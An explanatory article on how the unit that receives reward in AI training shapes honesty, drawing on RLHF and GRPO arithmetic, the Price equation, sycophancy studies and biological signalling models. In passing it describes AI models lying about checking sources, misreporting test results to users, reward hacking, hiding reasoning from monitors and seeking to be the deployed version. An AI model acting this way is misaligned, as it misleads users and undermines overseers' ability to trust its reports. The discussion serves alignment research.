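# What gets rewarded and who stays honest: tokens, episodes, agents, teams and populations in AI training

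## What training rewards, and what honesty means here

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, first used it widely to fit models to people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to prove theorems, write software or work in groups, and a program can often check the results.

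Every such scheme has to specify what the score applies to. A grader can score one sentence, a complete answer, or the joint output of five agents. The choice matters for honesty because a false statement can be rewarded as part of a larger output that scores well, and because agents that share a reward have different reasons to mislead one another than agents that compete for it.

### The basic update

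A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. In this sense the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to final result. In RLHF that usually means one prompt and one response, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), whereas an agent's episode can include many turns of searching, running code and reading the results.

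Training tries to raise the expected reward J, the average that the policy would earn over many episodes. The gradient of J is the direction in which to nudge the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that this average rises fastest. Finding it looks hopeless at first, since nobody can differentiate a human judge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard way round. Write J as a sum over all possible episodes of probability times reward. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. So the gradient of J is itself an average, of reward times the gradient of log p, and sampling can estimate an average. The log-probability of an episode then splits into one term per token, plus terms for the environment that do not depend on the weights and drop out.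 What remains is

∇J = E[ Σₜ A · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

where x is the prompt, yₜ the t-th token, π the policy and E the average over sampled episodes. A is the advantage: how much better an output scored than the average for the same task. Subtracting that average from the reward leaves the expected gradient as it was and makes the estimate less noisy. When A is positive, the update pushes up the probability of the tokens in the output; when it is negative, the update pushes them down.

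Suppose a model with no search tool is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. It answers, "It opened in 1932. I checked two sources." The grader is a program that checks only the year, which is right, so the reward is 1. If the model's average reward on this question is 0.5, the advantage is +0.5, and it applies equally to all eight words, including the false claim about sources.

The expected direct effect of this reward on the false sentence is zero. Once the year is written, every possible ending earns the same +0.5, including honestly stopping there, and over many samples those pushes cancel. They do not cancel exactly in any single batch, so the sentence becomes more or less likely by chance. But if the grader is a person who finds the mention of sources reassuring and scores it higher, the sentence earns extra reward by misleading the grader.

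### Comparing answers in a group

Some algorithms do give each token its own advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the final reward from each point in the text, and credits a token according to how the outcome compares with that prediction. The second network is typically about as large as the model itself and hard to train well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less computing power because it does not use a second network to predict rewards. The training program samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in the original experiments) and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result becomes the advantage of every token in that answer. The paper also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step,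 but later work usually starts from the whole-answer form.

This arithmetic already affects honesty. Suppose that seven of eight answers to a hard question admit ignorance and score 0, while the eighth guesses correctly and scores 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each admission gets −0.38. If the guess had been wrong, all eight would have scored 0 and there would have been no update. Under right-or-wrong grading, then, a guess can score higher than an admission of ignorance but never lower.

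*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes two biases in the formula. Dividing by the standard deviation favours lopsided groups, because it roughly triples the raw numbers in a group split seven to one but only doubles them in a group split evenly. The other bias arises because GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer. A wrong answer of 100 words takes a tenth of the penalty per word that a wrong answer of ten words takes, so padding, truthful or not, reduces the penalty on each word. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both biases. According to the textbook, however, removing the division also gives less weight to questions where only one or two attempts succeed, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

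### The ladder of units

The unit of credit is the stretch of behaviour, or the set of agents, that receives a single reward number. It can be very small or very large.

| Unit of credit | What gets one number | What the number lumps together |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or part of a word | Very little, though few graders can judge a word alone |
| Claim or step | One statement or one line of reasoning | A true claim and a misleading use of it |
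| Whole answer | Everything from the prompt to the last word | A right result and a false account of how the model got it |
| Conversation | All the turns with one user | An early falsehood and later candour |
| Agent | Everything one agent does in an episode | Its work and its reports about the work |
| Team | The joint result of several agents | Contributors and idlers |
| Winner of a contest | The rival that the judge prefers | Better evidence and better persuasion |
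| Population member | A whole trained model, scored over many tasks | Every habit the model has |

Large units create a practical problem as well as a moral one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit, notes that a single chain of mathematical reasoning may run to 30,000 tokens, while an agent's episode can take 100 turns and several hundred thousand tokens. If the agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of sound actions afterwards receive the same penalty. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about a hundred times lower when a pass-or-fail reward covers 100 turns than when it covers one. Finer methods exist, but most divide credit within a single agent's work. Only four of the survey's 56 core methods deal with several agents, which is little evidence for claims about teams of language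 models.

### Credit, selection and the shared network

The unit of selection is whatever is kept, copied or made more likely as a whole because of its reward. It can be the same as the unit that receives the reward. In population-based training, which trains many models at once and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones, both units are the whole model. The two units often differ. A company may train with one reward per answer, then compare several finished versions of the model and release the one with the best results overall. That release decision selects a whole model, including whatever else it does, even though each reward was for a single answer.

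Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes motives that this could produce: a model might come to care about the return on its current action, the reward for the whole episode, or being the version that gets deployed. The last of these could involve giving up reward along the way. Whether training produces any of these motives is a separate question. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that the same argument underlies very different hypotheses: that AIs will pursue reward itself, that they will acquire a patchwork of habits, or that they will end up with some almost arbitrary long-term goal. In each case, the argument is that an AI with that motivation would behave in ways that score well. Reward acts on behaviour, so a model that reports truthfully because it expects a check gets the same reward as one that reports truthfully everywhere, as long as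 the checks continue. Which traits become more common depends on how they correlate with reward, a relation that the Price equation from evolutionary biology expresses exactly.

Gradient training adds a complication with no close parallel in the table above. Whatever the unit of credit, the update changes the network's weights, and the same weights produce every token the model writes. A score given to one sentence can therefore change others. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows this for the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Some developers had proposed penalising bad behaviour only in the final output, so that the reasoning would stay candid and a monitor could read it. The reasoning still became less revealing, in two ways. A model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise the habit to its reasoning. And because later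 tokens depend on earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so it gets credit when the output scores well.

The spread can reach quite different tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports experiments on reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Models that learned to hack in a simple training environment also scored worse on separate tests of misaligned behaviour. This independently replicated an earlier finding, with each result averaged over four or five training runs. The effect was smaller under "inoculation prompting", where the training prompt presents the hack as permitted. This suggests that what a model learns from a reward depends on the surrounding text as well as on where the reward is applied. If all the members of a team are copies that share one set of weights, a reward that one member earns changes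 all of them.

### Honest to whom?

*Honesty* has several meanings in this literature. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines honesty as the match between a system's statements and its beliefs, and truthfulness as the match between its statements and the world. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues built a test on this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). They first put a model in a situation that gave it a reason to misstate a fact, then asked it about the same fact three times without that pressure to establish what it believed. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's own neutral answer, and counted a sincere mistake only as inaccuracy. The method needs a stable belief to compare against. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to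 be true.

For questions about training, it helps to define an honest signal by its effect on the receiver, as a message that lets the receiver form truer beliefs about what the sender knows or did. The idea comes from biology. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts a definition from research on animal communication, under which a signal is deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that would be appropriate if the signal meant X, the response benefits the sender, and X is false. The paper adds that withholding a signal can count, and that "benefit" can simply mean higher reward. The sender doesn't need to intend to deceive. An untrue signal that doesn't benefit the sender is an error rather than deception.

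Other sources define deception differently. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, quoted in *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), requires that the sender gain at the receiver's expense. This would exclude white lies, which *Alignment of Language Agents* deliberately includes. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) allows the receiver to be another AI, and its formal definition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's belief rather than with the facts. For training, it is useful to define deception as a message or silence that is reinforced because it gives the receiver false beliefs.

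It is hard to establish that a model says something false because misleading someone pays off. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and keeps quiet, which looks like deceit, but a coin flip produced the silence regardless of its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two false reports: denying a trade that happened, which protects the gains, and confessing to a trade that never happened, which protects nothing. If a model leans towards the false report only in the first case, that is evidence that the payoff from misleading shapes its preference, though the strategy may still have come from its training data or its prompt.

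The bridge example helps distinguish several behaviors that people tend to treat as the same. A model that claims to have checked sources when it has not is lying. If it did check, found a conflicting date and left that out, it is withholding. If it states 1932 as fact on a hunch, it is guessing, and it misleads the reader about what it knows even if the year is right. Any of these becomes deception in the causal sense when the false impression is what earns the reward. Free-riding means collecting a share of a group's reward without contributing to it, which requires no message. An idle agent on a team becomes deceptive only when it makes a false report, such as claiming to have reviewed the code, and continues to receive its share because of that report.

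We should ask AI systems for more than an absence of lies because, as *Truthful AI* notes, a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements trivially satisfies every honesty requirement.

Whether a message is honest can depend on who reads it. Suppose one agent writes software and a second tests it. If the tester tells the writer exactly which tests fail, and the two then tell the user that everything passes, they are honest with each other but deceive the user. An opponent in a game is a third kind of receiver, and the rules may allow players to deceive their opponents, as with a bluff in poker. The grader is a special case because its beliefs determine the reward. *Alignment of Language Agents* warns that any system with an incentive to convince a human may become deceptive, since a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth.

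### The competing proposals

Advocates of team reward would give every member of a group the same full reward, so that no member gains by misleading another. Those who worry more about free-riding prefer counterfactual credit, which rewards an agent for the difference it made compared with what would have happened had it acted otherwise. Others score single claims or steps within an answer, which makes false statements easier to detect. Researchers also disagree about whether reward should depend on the immediate step, the whole conversation or later outcomes. Some would leave the task reward alone and grade a separate report in which the model describes what it did. Contest designs reward whichever rival persuades a judge and rely on the other to expose falsehoods. Population methods score entire models and copy the best.

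Two disagreements recur across these proposals. One is whether agents that learn to tell each other the truth will also tell it to people outside the team. The other is whether the unit of reward matters as much as the grader's ability to distinguish true reports from false ones.

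## How to calculate whether a reward spreads honesty

The Price equation gives the change in the average of any trait across one round of selection or training. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how selection changes the frequency of genes. Applying it to honesty requires knowing how honest each member of a population is and how strongly the round reinforced that member. The population might be birds, AI agents working in teams, or all the answers a language model could give to a prompt.

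### Deriving the equation

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives Price's equation from definitions alone. Let qᵢ be member i's share of the population, and let zᵢ be its score on the trait, say 1 for an agent that reports honestly and 0 for one that does not. The average honesty, written E[z], is the sum of qᵢzᵢ over all members.

After the round, the member's share is qᵢ′. The ratio wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ measures how strongly the round reinforced it, so a w of 1.2 means that its share grew by a fifth. The new shares have to add up to one, which makes the average of w exactly 1. The member's successor may also differ from it in honesty, by an amount Δzᵢ. The new average is therefore E[w(z + Δz)], and subtracting the old one gives

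Δz̄ = E[wz] − E[z] + E[wΔz]

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, here E[wz] − E[w]E[z]. Since E[w] is 1, this equals the first two terms above, and so

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[wΔz]

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when, on the whole, honest members gain share from dishonest ones. The second term, transmission, covers changes that occur because successors differ from their predecessors. In population-based training, for example, the altered copy of an honest model may be less honest than the original.

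The derivation assumes nothing about genes or causation. Some biologists think this makes the equation empty. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Gardner quotes, compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. He grants that the equation can't be used to predict anything without further assumptions, but values it as a definition of selection that applies everywhere. In training, it is useful mostly as bookkeeping, because it separates changes that people easily confuse.

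### Between groups and within groups

When the population comes in groups, the covariance splits in two. Write W and Z for a group's average reinforcement and average honesty. With groups of equal size,

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + the average, over groups, of Cov(w, z) inside each group

The between-group part, Cov(W, Z), is positive if the more honest groups gain share. The within-group part is positive if honest members do better than their groupmates. The two parts can have opposite signs, and usually do in models of altruism. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, a simulation of altruists in colonies, selection within colonies tended to work against altruism, so selection among colonies had to offset that effect.

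In a small example with the same structure, two groups contain four agents each. Group A has three honest members and group B has one, so half the agents are honest. Every agent starts with 10 points. Each honest report adds 2 points to every member of the sender's group, including the sender, and subtracts 3 from the sender. The training program then copies agents into the next population in proportion to their points.

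| | Group A (three honest) | Group B (one honest) |
|---|---|---|
| Each honest member | 10 + 6 − 3 = 13 | 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 |
| Each dishonest member | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Group total | 55 | 45 |
| Group average | 13.75 | 11.25 |

The points add up to 100, so each one corresponds to 1% of the next population. The honest agents have 3 × 13 + 9 = 48 points, so their share of the population falls from 50% to 48%.

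To see where the loss comes from, suppose that each group divided its points equally. The honest agents would then hold three quarters of A's 55 points and a quarter of B's 45, or 52.5 in total. This gain of 2.5 percentage points is the between-group part, and it arises because the more honest group earned more. But the honest members of A hold 39 points instead of 41.25, and the one in B holds 9 instead of 11.25. These two shortfalls of 2.25 add up to the within-group part, −4.5 percentage points.

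Team reward divides the reward equally within each group. If every member receives its group's average, w is the same for everyone in the group, so it cannot covary with honesty there. The within-group part is therefore zero whatever the members did, and honesty rises to 52.5%. Giving each member the group's total instead would have the same effect, since only the proportions matter here.

The result also depends on how the honest agents are distributed:

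| Honest members in A and B | Between groups | Within groups | Honesty after individual reward | Honesty after team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | +10 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 and 1 | +2.5 | −4.5 | 48% | 52.5% |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | −6 | 44% | 50% |

With two honest members in each group, both groups average 12.5 points, so team reward leaves honesty unchanged. It keeps honest agents from losing ground to their groupmates, but it can raise honesty only when the groups' averages differ. If the program splits the eight agents into two groups at random, 36 of the 70 possible splits put two honest agents in each group. Averaged over all 70 splits, team reward raises honesty by only 1.4 percentage points.

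At the other extreme, complete sorting gives honest agents the higher score even under individual reward. An honest report lowers its sender's score by a net 1 point, because the sender gives up 3 points and gets 2 back, while each honest groupmate adds 2 points. Honest agents therefore score higher on average if their average number of honest groupmates exceeds that of dishonest agents by more than 0.5. In the three-and-one case, both kinds average 1.5 honest groupmates, so the honest agents trail by that 1 point, 12 to 13. Relatedness measures this sorting as how much more alike group members are than random members of the population. Gardner shows that Hamilton's rule, under which helping spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost, comes from splitting the same covariance in another way. Experimenters who evolved signalling robots varied both relatedness and whether they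 selected individuals or teams.

### What the example leaves open

Copying in proportion to points is a simplification. According to *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), some forms of policy-gradient training follow the replicator equation, in which a behaviour grows according to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Under that rule, the 10 starting points cancel out and the signs stay the same. A harsher rule that kept only the top scorer would give a very different result, because the next population would consist entirely of copies of group A's one dishonest member, who has 16 points.

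When all the members of a team share one set of weights, training makes a way of behaving more or less common. "Three honest members" then means that the model happened to report honestly in three of the four roles in that attempt. The training program also has to compare the attempt with other attempts, because team reward gives every member the same score, and subtracting the team's own average would leave them all with an advantage of zero.

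Imperfect copying can cancel the gain. Suppose team reward raises honesty to 52.5%, but one in twenty copies of honest agents comes out dishonest. That lowers honesty by 2.6 percentage points, to slightly below where it started. The calculation also covers only one round. If the program then mixes the agents so that both groups are equally honest, team reward produces no change in the next round.

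The arithmetic is the same for any other trait with the same payoffs. Suppose the 2 points come from overstating the team's results to a grader who cannot check them, and an agent who overstates puts 3 points' worth of effort into the false account. Team reward then raises overstating from 50% to 52.5%. So whether shared reward favours honesty depends on whether honest reports raise the score the grader gives.

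A positive between-group part doesn't show that honesty helped the group. If honest reports had no effect on scores, and group A averaged 13.75 only because it drew an easier task, team reward would still produce 52.5%. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, describes the biological version, in which a useless gene spreads because it happens to occur in high-quality individuals. He removes the effect by calculating the covariance separately for individuals of the same quality. The equivalent in training is to compare teams on the same task, or to assign tasks at random and average over many rounds.

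*Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviews 94 studies of group selection and argues that the two parts of the equation do not by themselves identify the level at which selection acts. If an honest report earned its sender 3 points and did nothing for anyone else, a group with three honest members would still outscore a group with one. The between-group part would then be positive even though group membership affected no one's score. To find out whether belonging to a group matters, an experimenter has to change who is grouped with whom and see whether the payoffs change.

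### The same equation in language-model training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for a single model. Each member of the population is now a prompt paired with one possible answer, and w is the probability of that answer after an update divided by its probability before. For any trait that can be judged from the text alone, transmission is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so the covariance is the whole change. They call it "trait hitchhiking" when a trait that the reward does not explicitly target rises or falls as training shifts probability between answers.

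Their first demonstration uses a table instead of a neural network. It has 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, all equally likely at the start. Every action has a hidden quality, and higher quality makes a reward more likely. Each action also either has or lacks a trait that doesn't affect the reward. Soubki and colleagues varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality, and ran 2,000 updates of GRPO with five random seeds. The trait became more common when it correlated with high quality and less common when it correlated with low quality. The sum of the covariances had to match these changes, because the equation holds exactly for a complete table. The demonstration therefore contributes a clear example of a trait spreading without earning any reward itself.

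The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer was B, except in one set of runs without hints. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, whatever the hint said. Each condition had three seeds and 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each.

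The experimenters measured the hints' influence by asking the model a fixed set of 512 questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They recorded how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint named that option than when the hint named the other wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time learned to follow almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right only 10% or 25% of the time, or there were none, the influence of hints was close to zero. The covariance estimates, added up over the run, came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Since the equation is an identity, that agreement mainly confirms that about a thousand sampled answers per update for each version of the hint are enough to estimate it. The more important finding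 is that rewarding only correct answers, with no grading errors, produced a model that repeats a user's mistakes.

The pattern probably arose because copying the hint was the easiest way to earn reward. Someone guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a hint with 25% accuracy doesn't help a guesser, while one with 50% accuracy doubles the guesser's score. The model could write at most 16 tokens, which left it little room to work out a product. Copying therefore differs from the trait in the table, which earned nothing itself but accompanied something that did. Soubki and colleagues call both "hitchhiking", and the covariance is positive in both, but the remedies would differ. Giving the model hints that are right no more often than chance would stop copying from earning extra reward. Removing a trait that merely accompanies good answers would require changing which answers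 carry it.

The experiment also doesn't show that the trained models lied, because it did not establish what a model believed the answer was before it saw the hint, which Ren and colleagues' benchmark requires for comparison. A model that has no idea of the answer and repeats a suggestion is guessing, though the effect on the user who made the mistake is much the same.

In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base for 20 updates on school mathematics problems and tracked its features, which are patterns of internal activity that a separate program had picked out. Transmission matters here because training can change how strongly a feature responds to the same text. When they froze the layers that determined the readings, the covariance predicted the step-by-step changes with a correlation of 0.98. When they let every layer learn, selection raised one feature's average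 by about 0.10 over the first three updates, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so it fell by about 0.05. For anyone monitoring a model's honesty through an internal reading, a falling "deception" signal could therefore mean that deceptive answers are becoming rarer, or that they are becoming more common while the model has begun to represent them differently.

These results all come from models of half a billion and two billion parameters on narrow tasks. The method also works only in retrospect, because calculating w requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues therefore call it accounting and leave forecasting to later work.

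### Where the sign comes from

An equation of this kind can show that agreeing with users covaries with reward, but it doesn't explain why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to measure the pressures behind such changes with a method called Trait Selection Decomposition. For RLHF, we can already trace part of the cause to the people who compare the answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) also derive a covariance result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, for prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. They analyse an idealised form of RLHF that raises reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. Under weak training pressure, the model becomes more likely to agree with the false belief if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is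 the starting model's probability of agreeing, so the shift is very small if the starting model almost never agrees. Under strong pressure, average rewards may not predict the direction of the shift, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse it.

To trace the reward back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user's mistake. The average log-odds of the raters' preferences determines which kind of answer the learned reward favours, and it gives lopsided preferences extra weight. Suppose that raters narrowly favour agreement, 60 to 40, in nine pairs out of ten, but favour the correction 98 to 2 in the tenth. The tenth pair outweighs the other nine, so the learned reward favours correction on average. Someone who only counted how often raters preferred the agreeable answer would wrongly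 conclude that the reward favours agreement.

To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the experimenters generated 128 answers to each prompt, instructing the model to agree with the user in half of them and correct the user in the other half. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Because the answers were written to order, this figure describes the reward models' preferences, not how often a chatbot would flatter users. Those preferences still predicted behaviour. When the experimenters sampled several ordinary answers and kept the one with the highest reward, larger samples increased agreement on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and reduced agreement on the others.

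Shapira and colleagues then calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, and Soubki and colleagues suggest a similar deduction for any unwanted trait. Neither group tested its proposal, though others had earlier reduced sycophancy experimentally with a similar penalty. The penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, but people often convey agreement through what they emphasise. If the detector misses an answer that endorses the user's mistake, the answer keeps its full reward and training will make such answers more common.

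## The case for rewarding the group

A penalty on false messages works only as well as the detector that triggers it. When agents fully share the team's reward, no detector is needed, because a lie that leads a teammate into a mistake lowers the liar's reward as much as the teammate's. Economists and biologists worked out this argument long before language models, and researchers in Lausanne later tested it on robots.

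### How much a costless message can carry

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. The message itself has no direct effect on either of them, but the receiver's action affects both. They showed that the sender will in effect sort the possible facts into ranges and reveal only which range the truth falls in. The receiver can gain more from listening when the two sides' preferences are closer.

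*Module 4*, a set of lecture notes by Jiang (2025), gives the usual example. A regional manager knows how much investment a branch deserves, a number m between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Head office wants to invest exactly m, while the manager wants a little more, m + b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual investment and the one it wants.

Exact reports cannot last here, but vaguer ones can. If head office believed exact reports, the manager would add b to each one, head office would learn to subtract it, and the manager would then add more. Suppose instead that b is 0.1 and the manager says only "low" for anything under 0.3 and "high" for anything above. Head office then invests the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A manager whose branch deserves exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those investments, and so has no preference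 between the two words. Managers of weaker branches prefer "low" and managers of stronger ones prefer "high", so all of them do best by telling the truth. With two ranges, the dividing line is at ½ − 2b. It reaches zero when b is ¼, and at that value or above, the manager's reports carry no information.

A smaller b allows finer reports. The manager can distinguish five ranges when b is 0.02, but only two when it is 0.1. With b at 0.1, head office's average squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing. Coarse reports hurt the manager too. The manager's average loss is head office's plus b², or 0.041, and it would fall to 0.01 if head office could count on exact reports.

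Team reward sets b to zero. Exact reports then become stable, because the manager no longer wants anything that head office doesn't, but they are not guaranteed. Even with identical interests, the sender has no reason to make messages informative if the receiver ignores them all, and the receiver has no reason to listen if they are uninformative. The model also assumes that the receiver knows b and allows for it, which is why a biased sender ends up vague instead of deceiving anyone. A receiver that has not yet learned to discount reports would believe inflated ones.

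Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, checked how far the pattern extends beyond this example. They generated random games, each with three states of the world, three signals and three actions, and measured common interest by how closely the sender's and receiver's rankings of the actions agreed. At each level of common interest, they searched 1,500 games for an equilibrium in which the receiver acts on informative signals. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest, but a few games had one even though the sender and receiver ranked the actions in opposite orders in every state. In a game they constructed to illustrate this, the receiver's actions carried 0.67 bits of information about the world, out of a possible 1.58.

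### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Biologists reached a similar result with a model of begging. In *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, a 1997 Web of Stories interview, the biologist John Maynard Smith explains the model, which he named after an English poet. The story goes that Sidney, lying wounded on a battlefield, gave his water bottle to a wounded soldier beside him. In the model, the soldier is either dying of thirst or merely thirsty, and only he knows which. He is also Sidney's brother, because natural selection would not otherwise favor giving him the water.

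*Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 1997) sets out the algebra. Each brother counts his own chance of survival in full and multiplies the other's by k, their relatedness. Suppose that giving up the water lowers Sidney's chance by 0.2, and that drinking it raises the soldier's chance by 0.9 if he is dying and by 0.15 if he is merely thirsty. The soldier wants the water if his gain exceeds 0.2 × k, and Sidney wants to give it if that gain exceeds 0.2 / k. Between these thresholds, the soldier wants water that Sidney would rather keep. He will then beg as if he were dying, unless begging lowers his own chance of survival enough to deter him.

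| Relatedness | Soldier wants the water if he gains more than | Sidney gives it if the soldier gains more than | Lowest cost of begging that keeps a merely thirsty soldier honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

At a relatedness of 1 the thresholds coincide, and a signal can be honest without harming the signaller. Maynard Smith's model confirmed that honest signals sometimes have to harm the signaller, but it also showed a range of cases he had not anticipated, in which signals are reliable without such harm.

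Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that the players need not be kin, because a common interest is enough, such as the stake that mates have in each other's survival. Full team reward creates the same stake artificially, since each agent's payoff counts as much to its partner as the partner's own. They also show that, in a version of the game where both players' circumstances vary continuously, signals kept honest by a burden on the sender can leave the two worse off. When their relatedness is below about 0.82, they do better with no signals, leaving the donor to guess. This strengthens the case for arrangements in which honest signals are free. Sharing only a little of the reward may not be enough, though, because free signals between distant relatives carry little information, according to *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives*.

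### Hamilton's rule

Maynard Smith took the idea of relatedness from the biologist W. D. Hamilton. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, Hamilton (1964) argued that evolution can favour behaviour that harms the animal performing it because a gene also succeeds through its copies in relatives. He defined inclusive fitness as an individual's own reproduction, excluding the effects of help or harm from neighbours, plus the individual's effects on those neighbours, each weighted by relatedness. The weight is 1 for a clone, a half for a sibling and an eighth for a cousin. In the second part, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), he stated that for evolution to favour altruism, a relative of relatedness r must gain more than 1/r units of fitness for each unit the altruist loses.

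An honest report can be altruistic in this sense. In the earlier example with groups of four agents, the sender of a report lost a net 1 point and each of its three groupmates gained 2. Under individual reward, honesty spreads if r × 6 exceeds 1, meaning that relatedness (r) is above one sixth. In large populations with random groups, relatedness is close to zero, so honesty declines.

Hamilton's model assumes non-overlapping generations, random mating and effects on fitness that add up, and he expected it to be accurate only when selection is slow. *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution* (Bourke, 2014) reviews evidence for the rule from birds, mammals and social insects. The assumption that effects add up is the doubtful one for messages, because a warning doesn't help a groupmate who has already heard it or doesn't know what it means.

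### Robots that evolved to signal

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) varied relatedness and the unit of selection separately. They simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not itself lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could, because only eight robots fitted round it and they sometimes pushed one another away.

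Each robot's genes set the 30 connections in its small neural network, and the first generation's genes were random. Every generation had 100 colonies of ten robots. Under individual selection, the 200 highest-scoring robots supplied the genes for the next generation. Under colony selection, all the robots in the best 20 colonies did. The experimenters either filled each new colony with copies of one genome, for a relatedness of 1, or mixed unrelated robots, for a relatedness of 0. They ran each of the four combinations of selection and relatedness 20 times for 500 generations, alongside controls in which the blue lights did not work. They also loaded an evolved genome into real robots, which behaved like the simulated ones.

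| | Colony selection | Individual selection |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Useful signals; more food than controls | Useful signals; more food than controls |
| Unrelated robots | Useful signals; more food than controls | Misleading signals; less food than controls |

In 12 of the 20 runs with clones under colony selection, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight runs they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Either code gave the receiver accurate information about where to go.

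In every run, unrelated robots under individual selection tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs the others still approached the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the attraction to light evolved before the deception. In their account, the robots at first flashed at random but gathered at the food, so blue light was brightest there and robots that moved towards it ate more. Once most robots did so, one that lit up elsewhere could draw rivals away from the food. The first step of this account is supported by a separate experiment in which robots forced to flash at random evolved an attraction to blue light.

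The split in the Price equation explains why either clones or colony selection was enough. Clones in a colony all have the same genes, and colony selection gives every member the same chance of reproducing, so either way dishonest robots cannot outreproduce honest ones in the same colony. The arena, the robots and the scoring were the same throughout, so the result is strong evidence that the unit of selection can determine whether signals inform or mislead.

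### Silence, and the amount of signalling

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), from the same laboratory, looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. The blue light was most informative about the food around generation 16, when the robots were still flashing more or less at random. As crowding grew worse, selection favoured robots that flashed less, especially near the food. By about generation 50, the robots were less likely to light up at the food than at the poison. Much of what the earlier experiment had counted as false signalling could therefore come from robots withholding their light at the food, which misleads other robots when the light stays on elsewhere.

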